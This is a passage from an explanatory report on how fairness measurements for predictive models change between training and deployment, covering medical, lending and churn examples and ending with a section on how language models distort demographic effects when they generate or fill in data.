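Overall accuracy was slightly higher in the cardiac units (79.7%) than in the general units (78.6%). The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, but it affected different age groups. Patients aged 45 to 64 had some of the lowest accuracy in the general units (78.8%) and some of the highest in the cardiac units (83.2%). An auditor who compared only the size of the age gap would have missed this change. The gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7.

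The tests showed that cardiac patients were older and more often male. Five of the 30 types of existing illness differed in frequency among patients with the same demographics. Treatments also differed among patients with the same demographics and existing illnesses.

The tests detected no change in the mechanisms for laboratory results and vital signs (p = 0.45) or length of stay (p = 0.18), but they had little statistical power. Balancing the causes of these variables required accounting for thousands of treatment features, and a classifier could distinguish the two kinds of unit with 87% accuracy. Few patients in one kind of unit closely resembled those in the other, so the weights were unreliable. The data also lacked the reason for admission, which Schrouff and colleagues consider a main cause of all the other variables.

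They then tried to correct the model by adjusting its predictions to equalize odds across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7% to 0.8% in those units, but it rose to 11.4% in the cardiac units, where the equalized odds gap also rose from 0.05 to 0.16. The adjustment relied on the pattern of errors in the general units, which differed from the pattern in the cardiac units.

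### Chest X-rays from six datasets

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a later and larger comparison in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston. The models covered four tasks, such as detecting an enlarged heart, and four ways of grouping patients by age, race and sex. They tested the models on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam, and measured how much more often the models missed illness in one group than in another.

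Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was much less consistent. In five of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, models with smaller fairness gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones elsewhere. In three more, the correlation was positive but weak. For fluid around the lungs, however, the gaps between age groups in Boston and those elsewhere had a correlation of 0.98.

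Yang and colleagues split the new gap into the old gap and the change in each group:

Gap in deployment = gap in training + change in group x1 − change in group x0

A model trained on Stanford data to recognize healthy X-rays wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at about the same rate at Stanford. In Boston, this error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points.

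This split identifies the affected group but not the mechanism. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reweights the data to replace one mechanism at a time, for example to find out how much accuracy is lost because hospitals annotate the same images differently. The number of combinations of old and new versions doubles with each added mechanism, reaching 1,024 with 10, so calculating every one soon becomes impractical.

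Developers without data from the new site can still choose among models. Yang and colleagues found that models whose representations encoded the least information about patients' demographics had smaller fairness gaps at other sites, on average, than models with the smallest gap at the original site. But choosing models this way could exclude those that use relevant information when a demographic characteristic affects the disease, as sex does for breast cancer.

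### Separating population changes from data faults

Lenders often wait months to learn whether borrowers repay. In the meantime, they can see that the features have changed, but not whether the applicants or the data pipeline caused the change. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) treats a failed computing job that writes empty values as a changed mechanism, just as it treats a change in how people behave.

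The two causes can look identical in the data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which users will cancel. If users listen less, more of them will cancel, but if the service fails to match some users to their listening records, their recorded activity falls to zero while their risk of canceling stays the same.

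They compared two existing ways to estimate current performance without new labels. Reweighting gives more weight to past users whose features are now more common. Optimal transport pairs current users with past ones and reuses the past users' labels, assuming the change did not affect outcomes. The table shows the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that combines precision and the true positive rate.

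| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' behavior | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Matching of records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well only for the cause it assumes. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had changed worked better than either method.

Leest and colleagues reproduce both causes in older labeled data. They use the pipeline's logs to find faults, such as failed matches or outdated files, and introduce the same faults into the old records at the current rate. They then reweight these records to match the current population, using only features that the faults did not affect. They run the model on the altered records and compare its predictions with the known outcomes. Repeating this with one fault removed shows how much repairing that fault would help.

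They tested the method on 15 prediction problems with artificially introduced faults. In data on loan defaults, when some features were missing, the average error in estimated accuracy was 6.7 percentage points if they assumed no change, 1.8 with reweighting alone and 1.5 with the full method. The full method was usually the most accurate, but for the F1 score in the same loan data, assuming no change gave a smaller error (2.9 points, compared with 3.4 for the full method).

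The method assumes that the engineers have identified the faults correctly. It also assumes that people who match on the features used for reweighting have the same distribution of other features and outcomes as before. In a simulated 12-week deployment of the music model, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled.

Leest and colleagues measured overall performance, not gaps between groups. To study gaps, an analyst would need to reproduce faults at each group's own rate. In the loan example, with two groups of the same size, the payroll database loses one in six verified records overall, but all the lost records belong to x1. If the lender removed one in six records at random from both groups, it would estimate a gap in average scores of −0.11, smaller than the original −0.13, when the true gap is −0.19.

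### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting suits a change in the mix of people when the rest of the process is the same. Singh and colleagues weight each training record by how common its features are in deployment compared with training:

Weight = P^dep(v) / P^tr(v)

This requires feature data from deployment but no outcome data. To estimate accuracy, the analyst must assume that people with the same features have the same outcome rate in both settings.

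A recording fault breaks that assumption. Suppose, as before, that the loan scores are exact probabilities of repayment, and that a database fault lowers the share of x1 with a verified record from 50% to 30%. A lender who reweighted last year's borrowers to match would predict that 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 49% of x1 will repay. In fact 55% will still repay, because the fault has not changed anyone's ability to repay.

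Reweighting also requires similar people in both settings. If a type of applicant is rare in the training data, a few records will get very large weights. Schrouff and colleagues capped the weights in their tests at 10, which makes the results less variable but leaves the settings less well balanced.

Reweighting the training data can't help if a type of example is missing from it. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes changes in the proportions of familiar types from the arrival of new ones. Suppose a model has no gap between groups on images from an old scanner and a 20-point gap on images from a new one. If the new scanner's share rises from 10% to 90% in every group, the overall gap rises from 2 points to 18. An analyst can predict this rise from training data that include both scanners, but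 not from data that include only the old one.

To handle new types of images in deployment, An and colleagues also train the model on unlabeled deployment data. They penalize it for changing its prediction when they alter an image in ways that should not matter, and try to make its predictions equally consistent in every group. This assumes that the same image has the same correct label in training and deployment, and that such alterations can link familiar images to unfamiliar ones from the same group.

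### Dropping features

If a feature's mechanism has changed, the developer can train a predictor without that feature. Singh and colleagues automate this choice with an algorithm that ranks every subset of features by error on the training data. It then picks the lowest-error subset for which the causal diagram implies that both the error for given feature values and the chosen fairness measure will carry over to deployment, and trains a predictor on that subset with a fairness constraint. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so the developer may first have to discard the least predictive features.

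Researchers tested the approach on about 24,000 intensive-care patients, predicting acute kidney injury. They removed about half of the women from the training data and deleted the results of one blood test from half of the deployment records. Predictors that did not use this test performed better in deployment than those that used every feature. Leaving out the test and also training with an equalized odds constraint cut the fairness violation by 47% and lowered a measure of predictive performance by 0.8%. Some of the benefit may have come from how the researchers filled in the missing results.

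The approach relies on the diagram. Without outcomes from deployment, the developer can check the condition for demographic parity, but not those for accuracy and equalized odds. Dropping a useful feature also reduces accuracy, and that loss may not be worthwhile if the change turns out to be small.

Sometimes the approach leaves no usable features. Schrouff and colleagues work out which inputs it allows in simple causal diagrams where the group affects both the features and the outcome. They use equalized odds for tasks where the outcome causes the features, such as diagnosis, and demographic parity for tasks where the features cause the outcome, such as risk prediction.

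| What differs between settings | Inputs allowed in diagnosis | Inputs allowed in risk prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | Features | Features and group |
| How the features arise | Group only | None |
| How the outcome arises | None | None |
| All three | None | None |

A predictor with no inputs must give everybody the same score, so it has no gap but is useless. This happens in the intensive-care study, and also in the loan example if the mechanism for income records changes, because W is the lender's only feature. Singh and colleagues' algorithm then returns no solution. The developer could still use the features with the lowest training error, but would have no guarantee of accuracy or fairness in deployment.

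### Repairing how a feature is recorded

If the underlying facts are the same and only the records have changed, the lender can fix the record-keeping and keep the predictor. For example, it could request payslips from applicants who are missing from the payroll database. If this recovers the missing records, the share in x1 returns to 50% and the gap returns to −0.13.

The repair has to restore the old mechanism for each group. If people in x1 find it harder to provide payslips at short notice, the share may rise only to 40%, which leaves a gap of −0.16. A full repair also restores any inequality in the old records. Even before the lender used the database, it could verify a smaller share of people with a steady income in x1 than in x0.

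The most visible fault may not be the most important one to repair. In week 6 of the simulated music service, one failure affected a large share of users, but repairing it would hardly have improved the predictions. In week 12, restoring an outdated activity file would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have found fewer of the users who went on to cancel.

### Collecting local data and retraining

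When several mechanisms have changed, or the tests are inconclusive, the most direct remedy is to collect outcomes in the new setting. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, a lead author on the X-ray study, recommends evaluating any outside model on your own data, and training on your own data if you have enough.

Many sites do not have enough patients to adapt a model. *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models* examined a hospital network with one large site and two much smaller ones. When the smaller sites used a model from the large site, its predicted probabilities became moderately less accurate, but these sites had too few patients to meet the guidelines for adapting it.

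Adding training data from another source can help one group and harm another. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) trained models on 1,000 patients from each of 12 American hospitals, then added 1,000 patients from another hospital. Depending on which hospital they added, the average change in accuracy for Black patients ranged from a gain of 4.2 percentage points to a loss of 4.1. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but reduced it for patients whose race was recorded as "other".

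Three common criteria for choosing the extra data did not predict whether accuracy for a group would improve: the number of patients from that group, their share of the data, and their similarity to the hospital's own patients. A better predictor was whether the extra data brought the model's rate of positive predictions for the group closer to the group's actual outcome rate. If these rates differ by 10 percentage points, the model must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. But to check this, a hospital needs local outcomes for that group, which it may not have.

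Tan and colleagues recommend combining a good choice of data with recalibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed outcomes. But recalibration did not protect every group from a bad choice of data. With the least helpful added hospital, it turned a 3.4-point loss for white patients into a 1.2-point gain, while increasing the loss for Black patients from 4.1 points to 5.9 and for "other" patients from 3.4 to 13.0.

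Schrouff and colleagues had a similar problem when they added the Australian and New Zealand skin images to the American training data. Overall accuracy in Colombia came closer to accuracy on the training sources, but the largest gap between age groups for the model's first guess only fell from 11.5 points to 11.4. The added images also included many more cancers, which created new differences between the training data and the Colombian data.

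Retraining on newer local data also has mixed effects. *Emerging algorithmic bias* studied models that predicted complications after 1.74 million operations on American veterans. The researchers trained the models on 2013 data and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023. Fairness changed over time in both the original models and versions updated to maintain overall performance. When fairness was deteriorating, updating sometimes restored it and sometimes made it worse.

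*Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* found that retraining a model of prolonged opioid use improved its overall ability to rank patients by risk. Disparities remained for Hispanic patients, people who had already used opioids and those with several serious illnesses.

Retraining also produces a new predictor. A fairness result for the old predictor does not apply to the new one, even if every other mechanism is the same, so the developer has to measure the gaps again.

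### Monitoring and not deploying

If the tests find no important change, the lender can use the predictor and monitor it. It can monitor the gap in scores by tracking each group's features as applications arrive. It can check equalized odds and predictive parity only once outcomes are known, so violations may take months to detect.

Monitoring requires enough cases from each group in every period. It can also raise false alarms, since a monthly test at the 5% level has a 46% chance of at least one in a year, even for a single variable. Roy and colleagues found that an alarm threshold tuned on one group of patients did not work on another, so each site may need its own. Because monitoring detects a problem only after it has begun, the lender should decide in advance how large a gap would lead it to suspend the predictor.

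Before relying on a predictor, a hospital or lender can run it alongside existing decisions without acting on its predictions. This provides local data at little risk, but does not show how people will respond once the predictor is in use. Schrouff and colleagues also suggest choosing tasks where errors do less harm, such as outlining a lesion in an image instead of diagnosing it.

If no usable feature remains and local data are too scarce to measure the gaps, the safest choice may be not to deploy the predictor, assuming the alternative is better. Loan officers can also treat groups unequally, so the lender should measure the same gaps in their decisions before rejecting the predictor.

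## When a language model generates the features

Ordinary supervised learning is the favorable case for a fairness test because the predictor replaces only the mechanism that produces the outcome. The features come from real people, not from the predictor, though those people and their records may change before deployment.

A language model can fill in missing feature values in a table. *Large Language Models for Missing Data Imputation* (2026) studies this use and notes that the models tend to invent values when the context is unfamiliar or insufficient. *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) tests a generator on the same task and measures how strongly the generated values for income and education depend on race and gender. Language models can also generate complete records of synthetic people. Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko (2026), in *Causally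 Fair Generation with Large Language Models*, give the example of an analyst who needs synthetic applicants to test an employment-support service.

### Scoring, filling in and inventing

The table shows where each mechanism comes from in these uses.

| What the language model does | Group and confounders | Mediators | Outcome or prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores real files | Real world | Real world | Language model |
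| Fills in the mediators and scores the result | Real world | Language model | Language model |
| Invents whole people | Language model | Language model | Language model |

Suppose a language model gives exactly the scores in the loan example, so a test on real files finds the same gap of −0.13. The lender later receives files that don't show whether the applicant's income was verified, and lets the model fill in this entry. The model marks income as verified for 80% of group x0 and 40% of x1, although the true shares are 70% and 50%. The average scores become 0.72 and 0.52, so the gap grows to −0.20 even though the scoring rule is the same. If the entry were missing from only a random 30% of files in each group, the gap would be −0.15.

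The test on real files could not have revealed this problem, because the model generated no income records during it. Corollary 2 doesn't apply here, since it assumes the mediators come from the same mechanism in both settings. If the model generates whole applicants, the mix of confounders in each group can change too. For example, the model might make members of one group too young.

### How Plečko tested ten models

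Plečko measured how the direct, indirect and spurious effects change as a language model takes over more of the mechanisms. The experiments used the same records for every model, drawn from the three American surveys on drug use, health and income described earlier. The ten models were all open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters. They included two each from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, plus Ministral 3 8B and Phi-4.

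For the drug survey, the three stages were:

1. The prompt gives a real respondent's age, sex, race, education and income, and the model supplies only marijuana use.
2. The prompt gives age, sex and race, and the model supplies education, income and marijuana use.
3. The prompt gives no facts about the person, and the model supplies everything.

Every prompt named the country, the year and the population, such as adults living in the United States in 2023. The model had to write a story of under 200 words that mentioned each fact, and the prompt listed the possible values for the facts the model had to supply. In one example story, a 24-year-old white woman named Sophia has a degree in environmental science, earns $30,000 to $39,999 from a part-time job at an outdoor-gear shop, and smokes marijuana monthly with friends.

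A second language model, Llama 3.3 70B, then turned each story back into data. For each fact, Plečko gave it a list of categories and recorded the one it assigned the highest probability. To check this coding, a person read 140 randomly chosen items, spread across the ten models. About 5% of the items were inconclusive because the story left out the fact or was ambiguous. Llama's category matched the person's for 96.4% of the rest.

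### Amplified, dampened and reversed effects

With three surveys, three stages and three causal paths, each model has 27 effects. Plečko calls an effect *amplified* if it has the same sign as in the survey but is larger, *dampened* if it has the same sign but is smaller, and *reversed* if the sign changes.

| Model | Amplified | Dampened | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 15% | 56% | 30% |
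| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 30% | 59% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 44% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 44% | 11% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 37% | 56% | 7% |
| Phi-4 | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 44% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 15% | 41% | 44% |

Depending on the model, 15% to 44% of effects were amplified and 7% to 44% were reversed. The paper says these percentages cover only effects that put the minority group or women at a disadvantage. But they are all multiples of 1/27, so they appear to also include the effects that favor minority respondents.

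The labels do not account for statistical uncertainty. Because of sampling error, even a model that reproduced the survey population perfectly would have some effects labeled as amplified and others as dampened. Three of the nine survey effects are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, so a small error could count as a reversal. The individual results with confidence intervals are stronger evidence than the labels.

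### Two reversals

Plečko examined two models in detail. The table shows one effect for each model, in percentage points with 95% intervals. As before, a positive number means the outcome is more common among African-American and Hispanic people than among white people along that path.

| Source of the data | Gemma 3 27B: direct effect on marijuana use | Qwen 3.5 27B: indirect effect on diabetes |
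|---|---|---|
| Survey only | −3.8 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome from the model | −1.8 ± 2.7 | 3.2 ± 1.3 |
| Outcome and mediators from the model | 4.3 ± 2.9 | −0.1 ± 1.8 |
| Everything from the model | −1.0 ± 8.3 | −6.3 ± 1.5 |

In the survey, minority respondents were less likely to use marijuana than white respondents with the same age, sex, education and income. The estimated direct effect was still negative when Gemma generated only the outcome. When Gemma also generated education and income, the direct effect, which depends on the mix of mediators, became significantly positive.

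The spurious effect also grew, from 1.8 points in the survey to 6.7. The three paths add up to a total disparity of −1.8 points in the survey, about 0.8 when Gemma supplies only the outcomes, and 10.6 when it supplies both the outcomes and the mediators. An auditor who tested Gemma only on real records would have missed most of the change.

The evidence that Gemma reverses the sign of the direct effect comes only from the stage where it fills in the mediators. When Gemma generated everything, the interval for the direct effect included both the survey's −3.8 and the reversed value of 4.3.

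Qwen's indirect effect on diabetes matched the survey well when the model generated only the outcome. It disappeared when Qwen also generated education, income, body mass index and exercise, and it became strongly negative when Qwen generated whole people. The direct effect, by contrast, fell from 5.7 points to 0.2 as soon as Qwen generated the outcome, so a test on real records would have caught that change. When Qwen generated everything, the direct effect was −1.8 ± 1.6 and the total disparity was −9.7 points, compared with 3.2 in the survey. Diabetes was therefore more common among the white people Qwen generated than among the minority people.

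### Models from the same family

A test of one model may not cover others from the same family. Plečko compared models by adding up the absolute differences between their 27 effects. The closest pair, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B, came from different companies and differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points per effect. The two Gemma models differed by an average of 4.5 points.

On average, models from the same family differed by 3.0 points per effect, compared with 2.8 when Plečko shuffled the family labels (p = 0.62). The comparison used only four pairs, so it could easily miss a moderate similarity within families. Still, it gives developers no reason to skip testing the model they plan to use.

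### Coding errors, prompts and the causal graph

The coder's error rate was about 4% in the human check, but the check doesn't show whether errors are equally common in each group. If the coder misread "no" as "yes" in 3.6% of stories about one group and made no mistakes about the other, those errors would create a gap of 3.6 points, almost as large as the survey's direct effect on marijuana use. The check covered only about 14 items per model, all from the drug survey, which is too few to rule this out. The coder also had to choose a category even when the story didn't give one. In their later experiments, Okanović and colleagues let the coder mark information as unavailable and generated up to four stories to get a complete one.

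Plečko used one prompt template, and other wording might have produced different people. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, tested six prompts on GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models predicted the vaccine attitudes of 340 Americans from six characteristics, including age, education and party. The prompts varied in formality and in where they mentioned the person's party.

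When Claude predicted people's confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, formal prompts made its predictions agree better with individual answers but moved its overall distribution of answers further from the real one. The other two models did not show this pattern. A developer therefore can't assume that a prompt that works well on one model or measure will work well on another.

The standard fairness model also assumes that the mediators and the outcome have no hidden common cause, but a generated story can introduce one. If the story's first sentence makes the character a student, that may affect both the income and the marijuana use that the language model writes later. Part of the apparent effect of income on marijuana use would then come from the character being a student. This problem doesn't arise when the prompt supplies every feature and the language model adds only the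 outcome.

The order in which the analyst replaces the mechanisms affects how much of a change each one accounts for. Suppose a language model scores both groups by the rule for x0, where a verified record adds 0.4, and also lowers the share of x1 with a record from 50% to 30%. The indirect effect goes from −0.06 to −0.16. If the analyst replaces the scoring rule first, the rule accounts for −0.02 of the change and the records for −0.08. If the analyst replaces the records first, the rule accounts for −0.04 and the records for −0.06. A lender who plans to use the model for both tasks needs only the final figure of −0.16.

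### What language models know about populations

The effects depend on probabilities such as how common each level of income is among people of a given race, age and sex. If a language model gets these probabilities wrong, its effects may also be wrong.

Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested this knowledge on 169 tasks from ten American datasets. In one method, they asked the model a direct question, such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and calculated its estimate from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". For example, probabilities of 0.01 for "yes" and 0.03 for "no" would give an estimate of 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%. In the other method, they asked the model to choose the probability from a list of ranges.

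A score of 100 means that the answers match the data to within sampling error. A score of 0 means that they are no better than treating all answers as equally likely or, on the harder yes-or-no tasks, always predicting the more common answer. The best average scores among the main group of open-weight models were:

| Type of task | Direct question | Asked for a probability |
|---|---|---|
| One characteristic given, such as age | 22 | 41 |
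| Two to five characteristics given | 17 | 33 |

OpenAI's commercial models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the open-weight models on a subset of the harder tasks. But giving the population average for everybody scored 46 on those tasks, and Plečko and colleagues note that if this baseline counted as zero, every model they tested would score close to zero. Web search did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero, and fine-tuning on samples of the real data helped only a little.

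This baseline matters for fairness because it gives every group the same estimate. Suppose 20% of x0 and 40% of x1 have some condition, and the groups are the same size. Answering 30% for everybody scores 50 on the harder tasks' scale but misses the 20-point gap entirely. Answering 35% for x0 and 55% for x1 gets the gap exactly right but scores only 25, so a benchmark score can't replace measuring the gap directly.

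### Newer models

Later tests suggest that newer models still have trouble with differences between groups. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) compared language models, including Gemma 4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, with survey answers from five countries on happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust. The study divided respondents into as many as 687 groups by characteristics such as country, age and education.

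Their accuracy measure is 1 when the model's answers match those of every group. Its median was 0.83 across 164 combinations of model version, question and way of asking, but giving every group the same average answer was at least as accurate in 157 of them. A separate measure, *structure*, is the rank correlation between how far apart pairs of groups are in the survey and how far apart they are in the model's answers. Its median was 0.06.

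Without extra training by the researchers, the developers' models usually gave answers that varied too little between groups. In nine of 52 combinations the answers varied too much, but the structure correlation exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine. The differences in a model's answers are therefore often between the wrong groups, and exaggerating them would not correct the answers.

Two other recent papers report similar results. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) found that a table of national results with no demographic breakdown predicted demographic groups' answers about as well as panels of simulated people did. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) found that a model reproduced some population shares closely but overestimated the share of people with a retirement account by 13.3 percentage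 points.

Models can also err in opposite directions. In Huang and Lee's data, 4% of respondents disagreed that vaccines are safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% would disagree, while GPT-5.4-mini predicted that nobody would. Both models were less accurate for Republicans than for Democrats. The prompts described real respondents, so these errors concern only the outcome mechanism. A model that also had to generate the respondents' education and income could get those wrong too.

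### Guessing a person's group

A language model can also work backwards, for instance by guessing an applicant's sex from their education, job and salary. Okanović and colleagues extend Plečko's framework to cover this case. They point out that such a guess has no causal interpretation, since a person's salary does not cause their sex.

Guessing people's group membership can badly distort a fairness test. Suppose a lender scores everybody by the rule for x0, so the true gap is −0.08. The lender has no data on group membership, so a language model guesses it, assigning applicants with a verified record to x0 and all others to x1. Everyone assigned to x0 then scores 0.8 and everyone assigned to x1 scores 0.4, which makes the measured gap −0.40.

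### Drawing the features from real data

Okanović and colleagues also propose a remedy in which a statistical model fitted to real data draws a complete set of values for a person, and the language model only writes them up as a story. The language model then no longer determines how education or income depends on race or sex.

They tested this on Plečko's three surveys and a simulated population with known effects. The table shows the average error, in percentage points, for the final outcome in each dataset when the method or model had to supply every attribute. The first row gives the average size of the effects.

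| | Total | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the effects | 6.56 | 6.82 | 2.62 | 2.98 |
| Error of Qwen3.8-27B, plain prompt | 5.06 | 6.54 | 1.66 | 2.70 |
| Error of Gemma 4-31B, plain prompt | 8.45 | 5.95 | 3.27 | 2.65 |
| Error of Qwen3.8-27B, values drawn from data | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Error of Gemma 4-31B, values drawn from data | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

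With a plain prompt, many of the errors were about as large as the effects. When the prompt included the correct probabilities and the language model chose the values, Qwen's error in the total disparity fell to 1.83 points, but Gemma's was still 8.96. Asking the models to reason first also helped Qwen but not Gemma, while drawing the values from data worked for both.

An accurate copy of the population includes its disparities, so the method can change the data before drawing from them, to remove the effects that the user selects. Removing all three effects cut the average total disparity in the final outcomes from 6.56 points to 0.54. The user can also keep paths that count as a business necessity, such as the effect of sex on salary through education.

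The method needs a believable causal graph and data that represent the people in question. If a lender filled in missing income records by drawing from last year's files, it would reproduce last year's shares of 70% and 50%. If the true share in x1 had since fallen to 30%, the filled-in files would still show a gap of −0.13, whereas accurate files would show −0.19.
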